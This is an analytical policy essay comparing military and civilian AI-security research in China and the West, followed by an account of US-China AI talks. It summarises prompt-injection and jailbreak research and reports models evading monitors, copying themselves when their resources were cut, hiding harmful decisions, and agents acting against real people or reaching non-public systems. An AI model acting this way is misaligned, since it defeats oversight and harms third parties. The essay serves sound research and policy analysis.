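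Chinese researchers rely heavily on English-language studies, and some American military researchers read Chinese work too. Yorkman and Reith, for example, cite a 2024 survey of AI agents when they discuss monitoring a model's replies. Their reference list gives its last two authors as Y. Wu and S. Ji, who are almost certainly Wu Yingcai and Ji Shouling of Zhejiang University. Wu Yingcai and Ji Shouling are also the last two names on the survey by Jiang and colleagues, which has a co-author from the nuclear weapons academy CAEP.

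The Australian Army Research Centre's short essay *Are Large Language Models Safe for Military Use?* makes a simpler argument. Ordinary language is ambiguous, unlike a programming language, in which each symbol has a strict meaning. A language model also takes everything in its input as part of its instructions, which makes prompt injection possible. If the model controls other software, the ambiguity carries over into that software's commands. The author finds this ironic, because armies have worked hard to replace imprecise speech on the battlefield with codes and fixed formats.

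The author accepts language models for low-stakes jobs such as searching and summarizing documents, but thinks they "may never be secure enough" for widespread use in the army. That conclusion is hard to defend, because soldiers also take orders in ordinary language and can be fooled, and armies manage this partly by limiting what any one soldier can do alone.

The diagnosis is better supported, since Jiang and colleagues also explain prompt injection as an attack that blurs the boundary between data and instructions. The Chinese standards committee TC260 groups prompt injection with jailbreaks, and so does the Australian author, who calls it a type of jailbreak.

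DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, is preparing to test systems in the field through its *SABER* program, which is meant to create a red team for AI in battlefield systems. The program focuses on autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft that could enter service within one to three years, rather than on language models. Researchers showed as early as 2014 that altered inputs can manipulate AI, but DARPA says nobody has demonstrated such attacks in operational settings, so the risks there "remain largely unknown".

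DARPA's call for proposals, *HR001125S0009 SABER*, describes a red team that would assess the "operational impacts" of weaknesses in AI. An attack's operational impact can differ greatly from its success rate. Suppose a painted pattern hides a truck from a drone's software in 60% of video frames. If the errors are independent, the software has only a 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, chance of missing the truck in ten frames in a row, so the attack would barely affect the mission. But the errors probably aren't independent, since the same pattern is on the truck in every frame, and finding the real figure would take a field test.

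### Western civilian safety work

The International AI Safety Report is a broad civilian assessment of the most capable AI systems. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second edition with guidance from more than 100 experts. The report divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which roughly correspond to the application, inherent and derived risks in TC260's framework. But TC260 counts AI that escapes human control as a derived risk, while Bengio and colleagues group it with malfunctions, next to ordinary unreliability.

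In the second edition of Bengio and colleagues' report, loss of control takes up only eight of about 51 pages on specific risks, while malicious use, which includes scams, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons, takes up 26. So most of the danger it describes comes from people too. Bias and privacy, which are prominent in the Chinese reviews, have no sections of their own because Bengio and colleagues narrowed this edition to risks at the frontier of AI. The first edition covered both.

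"Western" is also a loose label for the report. Two of its senior advisers, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, are at Tsinghua University, and one of its writers works for Concordia AI in Beijing. The report lists China, but not the United States, among the countries that nominated members of its advisory panel.

The British government's AI Security Institute is more concerned with what models do on their own. (It was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, a change that is hard to express in Chinese because *anquan* means both "safety" and "security".) In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) consider an AI agent monitorable to the extent that it can be "caught when it does something undesirable". They tested new models before release and found that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

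The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. When researchers told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes (closed test environments), recent models more often evaded a monitor that saw only their actions. These tests mostly measure what models can do on request, which is weaker evidence of what they would do unprompted. The tests still improve on the institute's earlier forecast, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which drew on 25 expert interviews.

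The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) also describes an example from the institute's own work. The institute gave agents internet access during a test of hacking ability, and in a small number of runs they took action against real people that went beyond their task. The institute paused its riskiest tests, then tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and reassessed how it designs the tests. A network team would do much the same after a break-in by a human hacker.

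### Chinese civilian work on deception and self-replication

Chinese civilian researchers also study models that misbehave without an attacker. In 2025, a team at Shanghai AI Lab tested whether agents would copy themselves without being told to, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. In one scenario, a surge in demand strained the system the agent managed. In another, somebody reduced the agent's computing resources.

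The team split self-replication into four stages: recognizing a need to act, deciding to replicate, making a working copy, and checking that the copy has achieved its purpose. More than half of the 21 models showed a tendency toward "uncontrolled self-replication". The scenarios gave them a practical reason to replicate, so the result doesn't measure how often agents would copy themselves in ordinary use.

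Researchers at Tsinghua University and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute ran 14,400 simulations with 12 models to study harmful decisions and deception in emergencies such as wars and pandemics (Concordia AI, *AI Safety in China #19*, 2025). Many models chose harmful actions without any malicious prompt and then tried to cover them up, and models with stronger reasoning were often more prone to this. This civilian paper deals with war more directly than the PLA university's jailbreak survey, whose abstract doesn't mention war.

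Other Chinese teams have studied how to supervise models that are more capable than people. One team, from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the social media company Xiaohongshu, had people judge critiques of an answer, or critiques of those critiques, instead of the answer itself. This was often easier and more accurate, but current AI models struggled to critique their own work this way.

### Ten cases compared

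| Work | Adversary | What needs protection | Measure of success | Remedy | Can the model act against its operators? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tao and colleagues (PLA university) | People who build jailbreaks | Safety training | Attack success rate | Adaptive defenses, common benchmarks | Not in the abstract |
| Jiang and colleagues (one CAEP co-author) | Hackers, abusers, data thieves | Users, owners, private data | Mostly attack success rate | Training, filters, monitoring | Only through harmful output |
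| Gao and colleagues (People's Armed Police) | Mostly none; leaks and errors | Secrets, commanders' decisions | Grades from military experts | Offline network, traceable data, checks | Only through bad advice |
| Yorkman and Reith (US Air Force) | Enemies who manipulate prompts or data | Secrets, missions | Near-perfect reliability | Access controls, human review, monitoring | Only by departing from policy |
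| Australian Army Research Centre | Anyone who can slip text into the input | Military operations | None given | Low-stakes uses only | No |
| DARPA | Enemy forces | Ground and air systems | Effect on operations | A lasting red team | No |
| Bengio and colleagues | Criminals, states, sometimes the model | The public | No single measure | No recommendation; a review of safeguards | Yes |
| Taylor and colleagues (UK institute) | The agent itself | Human oversight | Whether monitors can catch it | Monitors that block harmful actions | Yes |
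| Shanghai AI Lab's replication study | The agent itself | Control over copies | Stages of replication reached | Realistic tests | Yes |
| Tsinghua-led deception study | The agent itself | People in an emergency | How often models do harm and hide it | Simulated tests | Yes |

The difference over who the adversary is shows most clearly in descriptions of AI's faults. Nathaniel Bastian, the army officer who manages SABER, calls them "weaknesses that adversaries can exploit" in a DARPA news item. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes monitoring that can detect whether a system "pursues an unsanctioned strategy". Bastian is concerned with an enemy exploiting the system, whereas the danger in the primer can come from the model itself if it has too much access.

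Yorkman and Reith worry about propaganda because it could cause "operational confusion". Jiang and colleagues address the same technical problem but also treat it as a threat to the political system.

The measures of success are also hard to reconcile. Tao and colleagues favor automated jailbreaks partly for their "higher success rates". A model that resisted every such jailbreak would score perfectly on that measure, but it could still do badly on the British one if its actions and reasoning gave a monitor too little information.

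The proposed remedies overlap more. Tao and colleagues want "dynamic defense architectures", and several of the other teams want real-time monitoring, though they would monitor different things. Yorkman and Reith would compare a model's replies with examples of safe ones. The British institute also wants to monitor the tools an agent uses and the reasoning behind its actions.

In the last column, "safety" as Jiang and colleagues use it includes harm to "operators" (操作者). They mean harm from bad output, and their examples are biased or offensive text and malicious code that gets a company into legal trouble. In translation, the phrase could be misread as describing a model with aims of its own that turns on the people who run it.

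### Does national doctrine explain the differences?

In the last column, the cases divide by type of institution, not by country. None of the six defense-linked cases includes a model that acts against its operators, while all four civilian ones do. Two of the five Chinese cases include such a model, as do two of the five Western ones. This is evidence against national doctrine as the main cause, because in that case the Chinese cases should resemble one another more than they resemble Western work from similar institutions.

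That split is too neat, because these ten cases are hand-picked and both Chinese civilian studies were included because they deal with misbehaving models. *DeceptionBench*, mostly by researchers at the defense-industry university Beihang, doesn't fit it. *Governable AI: Provable Safety Under Extreme Threat Models*, which Concordia AI lists among notable papers of 2025, may be another exception. One of the two institutions behind it, the China Academy of Electronics and Information Technology, belongs to the arms company CETC. The subtitle is weak evidence, but it suggests that someone at CETC is interested in very strong guarantees about AI.

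Chinese security institutions also differ in how much attention they give to the risk of losing control of AI. The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, did not include it among the six risks he listed. Li Yan, of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank with close ties to the security authorities, has warned of losing control of advanced, self-learning AI. A 2024 essay by the head of an office at the same think tank discussed AI as a national security problem at length but did not explicitly address loss of control. If there is a doctrine on this subject, it leaves individual authors a lot of room to differ.

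Doctrine does help explain what each side wants to protect. Chinese content rules, the political passages in Jiang's survey and Chen's emphasis on political security all clearly come from Party policy. American military policy similarly but more narrowly influences Yorkman and Reith, who want models to learn department-approved terminology and follow the department's ethical standards.

### The habits of security research

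Security researchers usually start with an attacker, then ask what that person can reach and what they want. DARPA's program comes from this background. In the transcript of Tech Briefs' video *Meet SABER*, a speaker describes the study of AI's vulnerabilities as "the intersection of computer security and artificial intelligence". Yorkman and Reith likewise take their two groups of risk from established cybersecurity standards, under which users identify threats and vulnerabilities. Those standards have no obvious place for a model that pursues its own plan, which may be why misalignment was classified under misinformation.

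If this explanation is right, civilian security papers should look like military ones, and they do. The abstract of *A review of black-box jailbreak attacks*, by Tao and colleagues, closely resembles that of *Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026), a survey in a Maryland university repository. Both describe attacks that "circumvent safety alignment", present their classification as a first, and find defenses inadequate. The Maryland survey gives success rates of 90% to 99% for advanced automated attacks on open models and 80% to 94% for black-box attacks on commercial ones, though rates from different studies are hard to compare.

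Broader surveys are also similar enough that it would be hard to guess from their abstracts alone which teams had defense ties. *Security and Privacy Challenges of Large Language Models* (Amini, 2024), a survey from Florida International University, covers jailbreaks, data poisoning and leaks of personal information, as do Jiang and colleagues. Its examples come from transportation, education and healthcare. *A Systematic Survey on Black-Box Attacks in Large Language Models*, by Du, Xue and colleagues at Beijing Institute of Technology, one of the Seven Sons, discusses communication networks. It also describes attackers who exploit a model to produce malicious content.

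A paper's field also seems to affect its framing within a single institution. Beihang researchers, for example, have published both surveys of attacks and *DeceptionBench*. This comparison is partly circular, because a paper about deception will naturally feature a deceptive model. A field's habits are better at explaining how researchers treat a subject than why they chose it.

Security research could easily cover models that disobey. Companies already worry about employees who misuse their access, and an AI agent given a password and a task is in a similar position. The British institute uses AI monitors alongside traditional network monitoring, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped it improve its defenses after the incident with its agents.

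The publication dates may explain some of the difference too. The Australian author wrote when agents were still unreliable, and a chatbot that only answers questions has few ways to resist anyone. Agents in late 2026 carry out long tasks with little supervision. But the Shanghai and Tsinghua studies came out in 2025, before Tao's survey, so researchers in China could already read about misbehaving agents.

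### What each institution may publish

Military researchers can't publish everything they know. Bastian's (2025) slides for the first public meeting of DARPA's SABER program, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, are labeled "Approved for Public Release", and the agenda for the open session includes a security review. If the program succeeds, its most useful results will be descriptions of how to defeat American weapons, which DARPA is unlikely to release.

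Chinese military authors have similar constraints, such as the secrecy rules the People's Armed Police team had to consider. Civilian institutes seem freer to report embarrassing results. The British institute published an account of its own agents acting against real people, which a weapons laboratory in either country would probably find much harder to do.

Secrecy probably explains why so much public military work, in both the United States and China, consists of surveys and program descriptions, but it explains the missing fifth column less well. A study of whether DeepSeek or Claude deceives its users would reveal no military secret, and the Beihang team was able to publish *DeceptionBench*.

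Sponsors can also influence the choice of subject. A DARPA contractor will write about enemy attacks because that is what the agency is paying for. The sponsors of the Chinese surveys are less clear. Tao's survey had one grant from China's national science foundation and Jiang's had two. All three have the "U" numbers typical of joint funds, in which a second organization may help choose the topics. The numbers alone don't identify that organization, so it could be a defense body, a province or an ordinary company.

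## Prospects for technical dialogue

Public accounts of official US-China talks on AI name diplomats and trade officials on the Chinese side, but no one from the PLA, the nuclear weapons academy CAEP or the Ministry of State Security. American and Chinese researchers already read and cite each other's work on attacks against language models, but their governments have barely begun to discuss the subject.

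### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The US and Chinese governments held their first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and it went badly. McGuire, who led US-China AI policy on President Biden's National Security Council, writes in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* (2026) that Washington sent technical experts who outlined the greatest shared risks, while Beijing sent diplomats who complained about US export controls on AI chips. Singer's *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026) gives a similar account and adds that the two sides had expected different conversations. Both accounts are American, and neither mentions a Chinese defense or security body.

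In November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. McGuire considers this agreement sensible but a poor model for others, because nuclear weapons are probably the only military capability for which both countries would willingly give up the advantages of AI. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University is more hopeful. In a summary of Chinese expert opinion from Concordia AI's newsletter, *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026), Sun proposes extending the agreement to other nuclear powers and adding detailed procedures for assessing risk, but thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic.

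Formal talks on AI then stopped for two years. When Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to restart them. The Chinese announcement did not describe their scope. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the aim was to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminals. He expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they took about 18 weeks to begin.

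The talks took place in New York on September 20, as part of a round of trade negotiations. Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng led his country's delegation and met Bessent and the US trade representative, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Only one sentence of that report is about AI, despite its headline. China's commerce ministry called the talks the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The published accounts name only the leading officials, so defense or security staff could have attended.

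Xi's state visit to Washington followed a few days later. China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the official Chinese list of results. The seventh is a regular AI dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. Below the list, it reports a separate agreement between the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The text does not connect the memorandum with AI, so the PLA will apparently have its own channel, which may or may not cover AI.

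The two governments used different names for the new dialogue. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, and said that both sides had agreed to the term. The Chinese version uses "AI" throughout. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which also differ slightly on when the next exchange was due, "by" November in the American version and "in" November in the Chinese one.

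Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi said the two countries should communicate more to guard against the security risks of AI and keep it under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had also agreed on military AI. Xinhua's account does not mention this.

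Bessent described the military agreement in two ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions", then that AI should not act alone in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The second promise is much weaker. A drone that chooses which truck to hit makes a military decision, but few commanders would call the strike a major action. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the pledge will work. Writers in *PLA Daily* disagree about whether commanders should keep intervening during an operation or mostly set limits beforehand, and both groups could say they were following the pledge.

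The next formal dialogue may have been delayed. On November 24, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026) wrote in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* that it was still set for that month, but neither government appears to have announced by early December that it had taken place. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### What 13 experts thought possible

Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat and a fellow at the research group GovAI, asked 13 people before the September summit what such a dialogue could achieve. Seven were former US officials who had taken part in government talks with China under Obama, Trump or Biden. The other six work on AI safety and take part in unofficial talks between experts, known as Track II. (Track I talks are between governments.)

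Each person rated 12 possible topics from 1 to 5 for feasibility and value. Feasibility meant the chance that a government dialogue would make meaningful progress on the topic, and value meant how much the topic mattered for reducing serious risks from advanced AI. Kimmel drew the topics from news coverage and from an earlier paper on promising subjects for US-China talks.

The former officials rated only two topics above 50% for feasibility. One was nuclear risk, on which the governments had already reached an agreement. The other was using new AI models to find and fix flaws in open-source software, which both countries depend on. The Track II group was more optimistic about nearly every topic and considered the topics more urgent.

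When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, four subjects ranked highest: chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats that AI might make easier; biosecurity controls on models; dangers from non-state actors; and nuclear risk. Kimmel recommends a working group that starts with the first three, where the two governments' interests generally align. But only nuclear risk also passed 50% with the former officials, so the case for starting with the other three depends on their value and on the optimism of people who have not negotiated on these subjects.

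The sample is too small for fine distinctions. One official's rating could move a topic from just above the middle of the scale to just below it. If six officials rated a topic 3 for feasibility, the average would be 3.14 if the seventh rated it 4, but 2.86 if the seventh rated it 2. Kimmel chose the officials from professional contacts and found the others through contacts and referrals, so people with similar views may be overrepresented.

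The official group was also entirely American. Its members know how earlier talks failed, but they can only guess what Beijing would accept now. The two groups may differ because the officials have learned from experience that good ideas often fail for political reasons, or because they rely too heavily on lessons from a time when neither government took AI as seriously. The poll is best read as a list of sensible places to start, with some warning about how hard each would be.

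### Legal and political barriers

The institutions in this field are among the hardest in China for Americans to work with. The Seven Sons of National Defense, the PLA's National University of Defense Technology and CAEP are all on the US Commerce Department's Entity List, so companies and universities generally need a license to send them controlled American goods, software or technology. A 2020 presidential proclamation also bars many Chinese graduate students and researchers with military ties from entering the United States.

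These rules allow some contact. Published research is outside the export rules, so an American can read a Beihang paper, repeat its experiment and discuss the results at a conference. That exclusion doesn't cover an unpublished attack tool or a private set of test questions. Many universities will probably avoid the subject rather than pay lawyers to determine what is allowed.

Joint research continues despite the restrictions. In 2025 Strider Technologies, a private intelligence company, counted nearly 2,500 papers from 2024 that American institutions wrote with PLA-affiliated institutes, down from a peak of more than 3,500 in 2019. Strider sells this kind of analysis to governments and companies that worry about such ties, so it has a commercial reason to find many of them. The count is decent evidence that the restrictions have reduced contact without ending it, but because it covers science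 and engineering in general, it provides almost no evidence about language model security.

China is also creating barriers. On October 16, 2026, its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, an article carried by AsiaOne. The draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases. Until a final list takes effect, exporters must register the listed technologies in advance, according to *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* in the newsletter ChinaTalk.

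Both countries treat published work as safe to exchange. That includes surveys and public benchmarks, which defense-affiliated authors already produce in large numbers, but excludes much of what would be most useful to a foreign tester, such as unpublished test questions that a model failed.

Talks can also collapse for reasons unrelated to AI. After Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan in 2022, China suspended several military and law enforcement dialogues, along with talks on climate change. During the spy balloon crisis of 2023, the US defense secretary tried to reach his Chinese counterpart on a line set up for such emergencies, but the PLA did not connect the call. Kimmel fears that an AI hotline could go unused in the same way.

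### What each side would have to reveal

A technical dialogue could cover anything from vocabulary to working attacks. A government would give up almost nothing by discussing vocabulary, but sharing a working attack would give a rival the means to carry it out.

| Subject | What a government would reveal | What it might gain |
|---|---|---|
| Shared definitions | Little beyond published policy | Agreements that mean the same thing in both languages |
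| Test methods | How well it can measure a danger | Results that both sides can compare |
| Incident reports | Its failures, and how it noticed them | Less chance of mistaking an accident for an attack |
| Defenses | What its safeguards can and can't stop | Better protection against criminals and terrorists |
| Unpublished attacks | Working methods of breaking models | Early repairs, if the other side reports the flaw instead of using it |

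Definitions are the easiest place to start. In Concordia AI's newsletter, Xiao Qian, also of Tsinghua, lists "dialogue on terminology and risk frameworks" among realistic subjects. Kimmel warns that an agreement means little if the two countries define its terms differently, citing Xi's call for AI that is "secure and controllable". A joint statement that AI must remain controllable could mean either that engineers must be able to switch it off or that it must run on Chinese chips.

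Negotiators could avoid some of these misunderstandings by agreeing on examples instead of definitions. They might ask whether a model that disabled one shutdown script was out of control. If the delegations gave different answers, they would have found the disagreement before a crisis. For Bessent's pledge, discussing a few hypothetical operations would clarify what each side means by "major" and by a human being "involved".

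Discussing test methods would reveal a little more. Singer wants the two countries to talk about how to test models for extreme risks, including how to organize red teams. He would exclude both the prompts they use to extract sensitive data and specialist knowledge of subjects like biology that could itself increase the danger.

This division is workable because many of the problems with existing tests come from scoring. Success rates depend on the judge and the number of tries, so the same model could pass a safety threshold in one country and fail it in the other. American and Chinese teams could score the same few hundred published replies, in both languages, and compare their verdicts. None would need to be new or dangerous. The exercise would also help fill a research gap, since the best recent comparison of automated judges used only English.

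A government would reveal more by sharing its test results than by sharing its methods. If a model had a high failure rate on questions about weapons, a rival would know to attack that model. Methods can also be revealing, because a detailed test for one kind of cyberattack suggests that someone in the government is worried about it.

An official channel for incident reports already exists, but little else about it is public. Bessent wants either government to be able to warn the other promptly of a serious incident involving one of its models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that officials have not said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents would count or what should happen after an alert. The article also cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared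 criteria, one side could mistake a technical fault for an attack.

If engineers at a Chinese power company noticed an AI agent probing their network from servers in the United States, it could be an American company's test gone wrong, a criminal using a stolen account or an intelligence operation. A quick message explaining an accident could prevent retaliation, but a government caught spying would have reason to send the same message. The United States and China had a similar problem in 2015, when they agreed not to support cyber theft "with the intent" of helping their companies. Kimmel considers that agreement unenforceable because neither side trusted the other to judge intent. An incident channel would work better if the sender had to include details the recipient could check, such as when the agent started running and which addresses it used.

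A hotline between Washington and Beijing would also be of little use if AI companies took months to report incidents to anyone. In June 2026, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. The Australian government did not learn of this until September, according to the trade publication Information Age.

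Defenses are hard to share. General designs are already public, including Wu Jiangxing's proposal to have differently built components check one another, so a useful exchange would cover how well a defense works on a real system. That information also shows where the defense fails. American companies might be reluctant to help improve a filter that blocks instructions for making a nerve agent, because it could be retrained to block criticism of the Chinese Communist Party.

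Repairing open-source software, the former officials' second feasible topic, is in this category. Both countries would benefit from the repairs, but whoever learns of a flaw could exploit it before it is fixed. A 2021 Chinese rule requires companies to report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days, so an American lab that warned a Chinese company would in effect be warning the Chinese government. Kimmel suggests that a statement of principles might help, and this would be easier than a joint repair program.

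Unpublished attacks should stay off the agenda. Some jailbreaks work on models from different developers, so an attack that one government disclosed as a warning could be used against its own companies' models. Neither side could check whether the other had stopped using it. A weapons laboratory or an intelligence agency also has little reason to give up a method that still works. The possible exception is an emergency, such as a simple attack that gets a popular open model to help with a biological weapon. Both governments would want to know about such an attack, because the developer could not recall copies of the model that people had already downloaded.

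### Talk now, or apply pressure first?

The University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) argues that the United States has a national security interest in AI safety talks even if it distrusts China, keeps its best models to itself and does not slow down. A terrorist could misuse a Chinese model in New York or an American one in Shanghai, and neither government can prevent both.

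Singer also thinks conditions have improved since Geneva. Shanghai AI Lab now has its own tests for extreme risks, and Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, described the results as similar to his company's. Models have begun to find software flaws that experts missed for decades, and Chinese models will probably soon be able to do the same. Singer rejects any deal that trades chips for safety promises and does not expect a grand bargain.

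Several Chinese experts also want talks. The view most relevant to the security ministries comes from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, the think tank with close ties to the security authorities. In a May 2026 essay, summarized in Concordia AI's newsletter, it warned that loss of control over AI could cause nuclear, biological, financial and other security problems, and argued that only China and the United States have the capacity to lead a response. The essay shows that an institution with such ties was free to argue for talks, but not that the Ministry of State Security wants them.

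Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports exchanges on incident reports, test methods and red teaming, but only if they are reciprocal, a condition American negotiators may find awkward. In Cai's view, China would not accept a passive role in a risk assessment system that the United States had designed alone.

McGuire is much more skeptical. McGuire accepts that the two countries share an interest in keeping dangerous models from terrorists and will eventually have to cooperate. But McGuire thinks China's leaders care more about catching up with the United States, which China trailed by about eight months when the article appeared, and treat safety talks as a way to obtain American technology. The main evidence for this is the complaints made in Geneva about chips.

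McGuire also points to China's long refusal to accept serious arms control. Leading PLA strategists have described arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages. American and Soviet leaders made progress only after the Cuban Missile Crisis frightened them, and China has never had a comparable experience. McGuire therefore expects Beijing to reject any agreement that would limit its AI, or to sign one and break it, since nobody could verify compliance.

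The proposal combines a dialogue restricted to safety with "maximum pressure". Washington would close the gaps in its export controls, including overseas purchases and rented computing power. McGuire believes this could widen the American lead to between 18 and 24 months. China might then see American AI as so dangerous that it would accept limits on its own models in return for even modest limits on American ones.

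There are good reasons to doubt the last step of McGuire's argument. If PLA strategists already think that arms control protects the leading power's advantages, a larger American lead would seem to confirm it. Kimmel draws the opposite lesson from nuclear weapons, arguing that China now appears to be racing for parity instead of negotiating from behind and could do the same with AI. McGuire's historical examples don't settle whether pressure would make China more eager for an agreement or more determined to catch up first.

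The Geneva talks are also limited evidence. They were a single meeting, held before China had put much effort into extreme risks, and both published accounts come from the American side. They do show that China was willing to use safety talks to discuss chips.

The two countries made it easier to link AI risk to tariffs by holding the September talks within the trade mechanism, where the same officials were responsible for both. McGuire wants export controls kept out of the AI dialogue, and Kimmel wants them left to the economic channels. Either is hard to do when one delegation handles both AI and trade. A separate AI working group with its own technical staff would suit McGuire and Kimmel, and probably Singer.

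The Trump administration has tried something close to McGuire's combination. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centers that Chinese companies can rent. Xi still called for more communication on AI, which suggests that some pressure is compatible with talks. But China had not accepted any new limits, so this is not evidence that pressure produces concessions.

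McGuire's objections are strongest against binding limits on what a country can build. They apply much less to definitions or scoring methods, because each side can benefit from knowing what the other means by "incident" without trusting it. Talks on these topics also wouldn't help China much in catching up, as long as the examples were already public. Even McGuire accepts that a dialogue could build relationships for later negotiations. The risk is that the talks absorb attention, produce a pleasant statement every few months and become an excuse to put off anything harder. Kimmel thinks both governments may sometimes want talks for that purpose.

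More ambitious plans are further from adoption. Plan A, which Kimmel describes, would have both countries declare their computing power and pause the training of new models by 2029. China is hesitant to offer the transparency this would require and may see the proposal as an attempt to contain it. Trump rejected global regulation of AI at the Shenzhen summit, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), so Washington isn't close to such an agreement either.

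### Civilian counterparts

Foreign institutes can discuss jailbreaks with Chinese civilian organizations instead of a PLA university. IAPS suggests Shanghai AI Lab, CAICT and TC260 as partners, and they work on many of the same problems. Chinese civilian researchers have also done more research than their defense-affiliated colleagues on models that copy themselves or hide harmful decisions, which makes them a better match for a body like Britain's AI Security Institute.

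Kimmel cites Concordia AI's count of 12 unofficial (Track II) dialogues on AI between China and the West, and wants the governments to draw on them. He also suggests that Washington ask the public which safety efforts would fail without the other country's help, as it asked for comments on the new US-China Board of Trade. Singer would involve the AI companies, while keeping their commercial interests in mind. Chinese companies may now have more to contribute. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, thinks that China's AI industry is finding it harder to treat safety as a minor concern.

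Chinese institutions are civilian to different degrees. Tsinghua has an agreement to expand its defense research, CAICT has published a report with a police co-author, and TC260 works under the internet regulator, which also runs censorship. A foreign institute that refused to work with anyone who had such ties would have few partners. A more practical rule would be based on the subject of the work and the material shared. Scoring published replies with Tsinghua is low-risk, while giving unpublished attacks to a company could be dangerous even if it has no defense ties.

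Civilian talks also leave out the people whose decisions may matter most in a war. TC260 can explain what "loss of control" means in its framework, but it cannot tell the United States when a PLA commander has to approve a strike. An academic at Fudan cannot promise that a military unit will report a runaway agent. If the pledge Bessent described is to have any substance, military officers will eventually have to discuss it.

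The planned memorandum on military crisis communication would be a natural place for the two armed forces to exchange short public statements of what they mean by human involvement, with examples. They could also say which office to call if an AI system behaved unexpectedly near the other's ships or aircraft. Neither would have to reveal how its systems work, but the PLA would have to answer when called.
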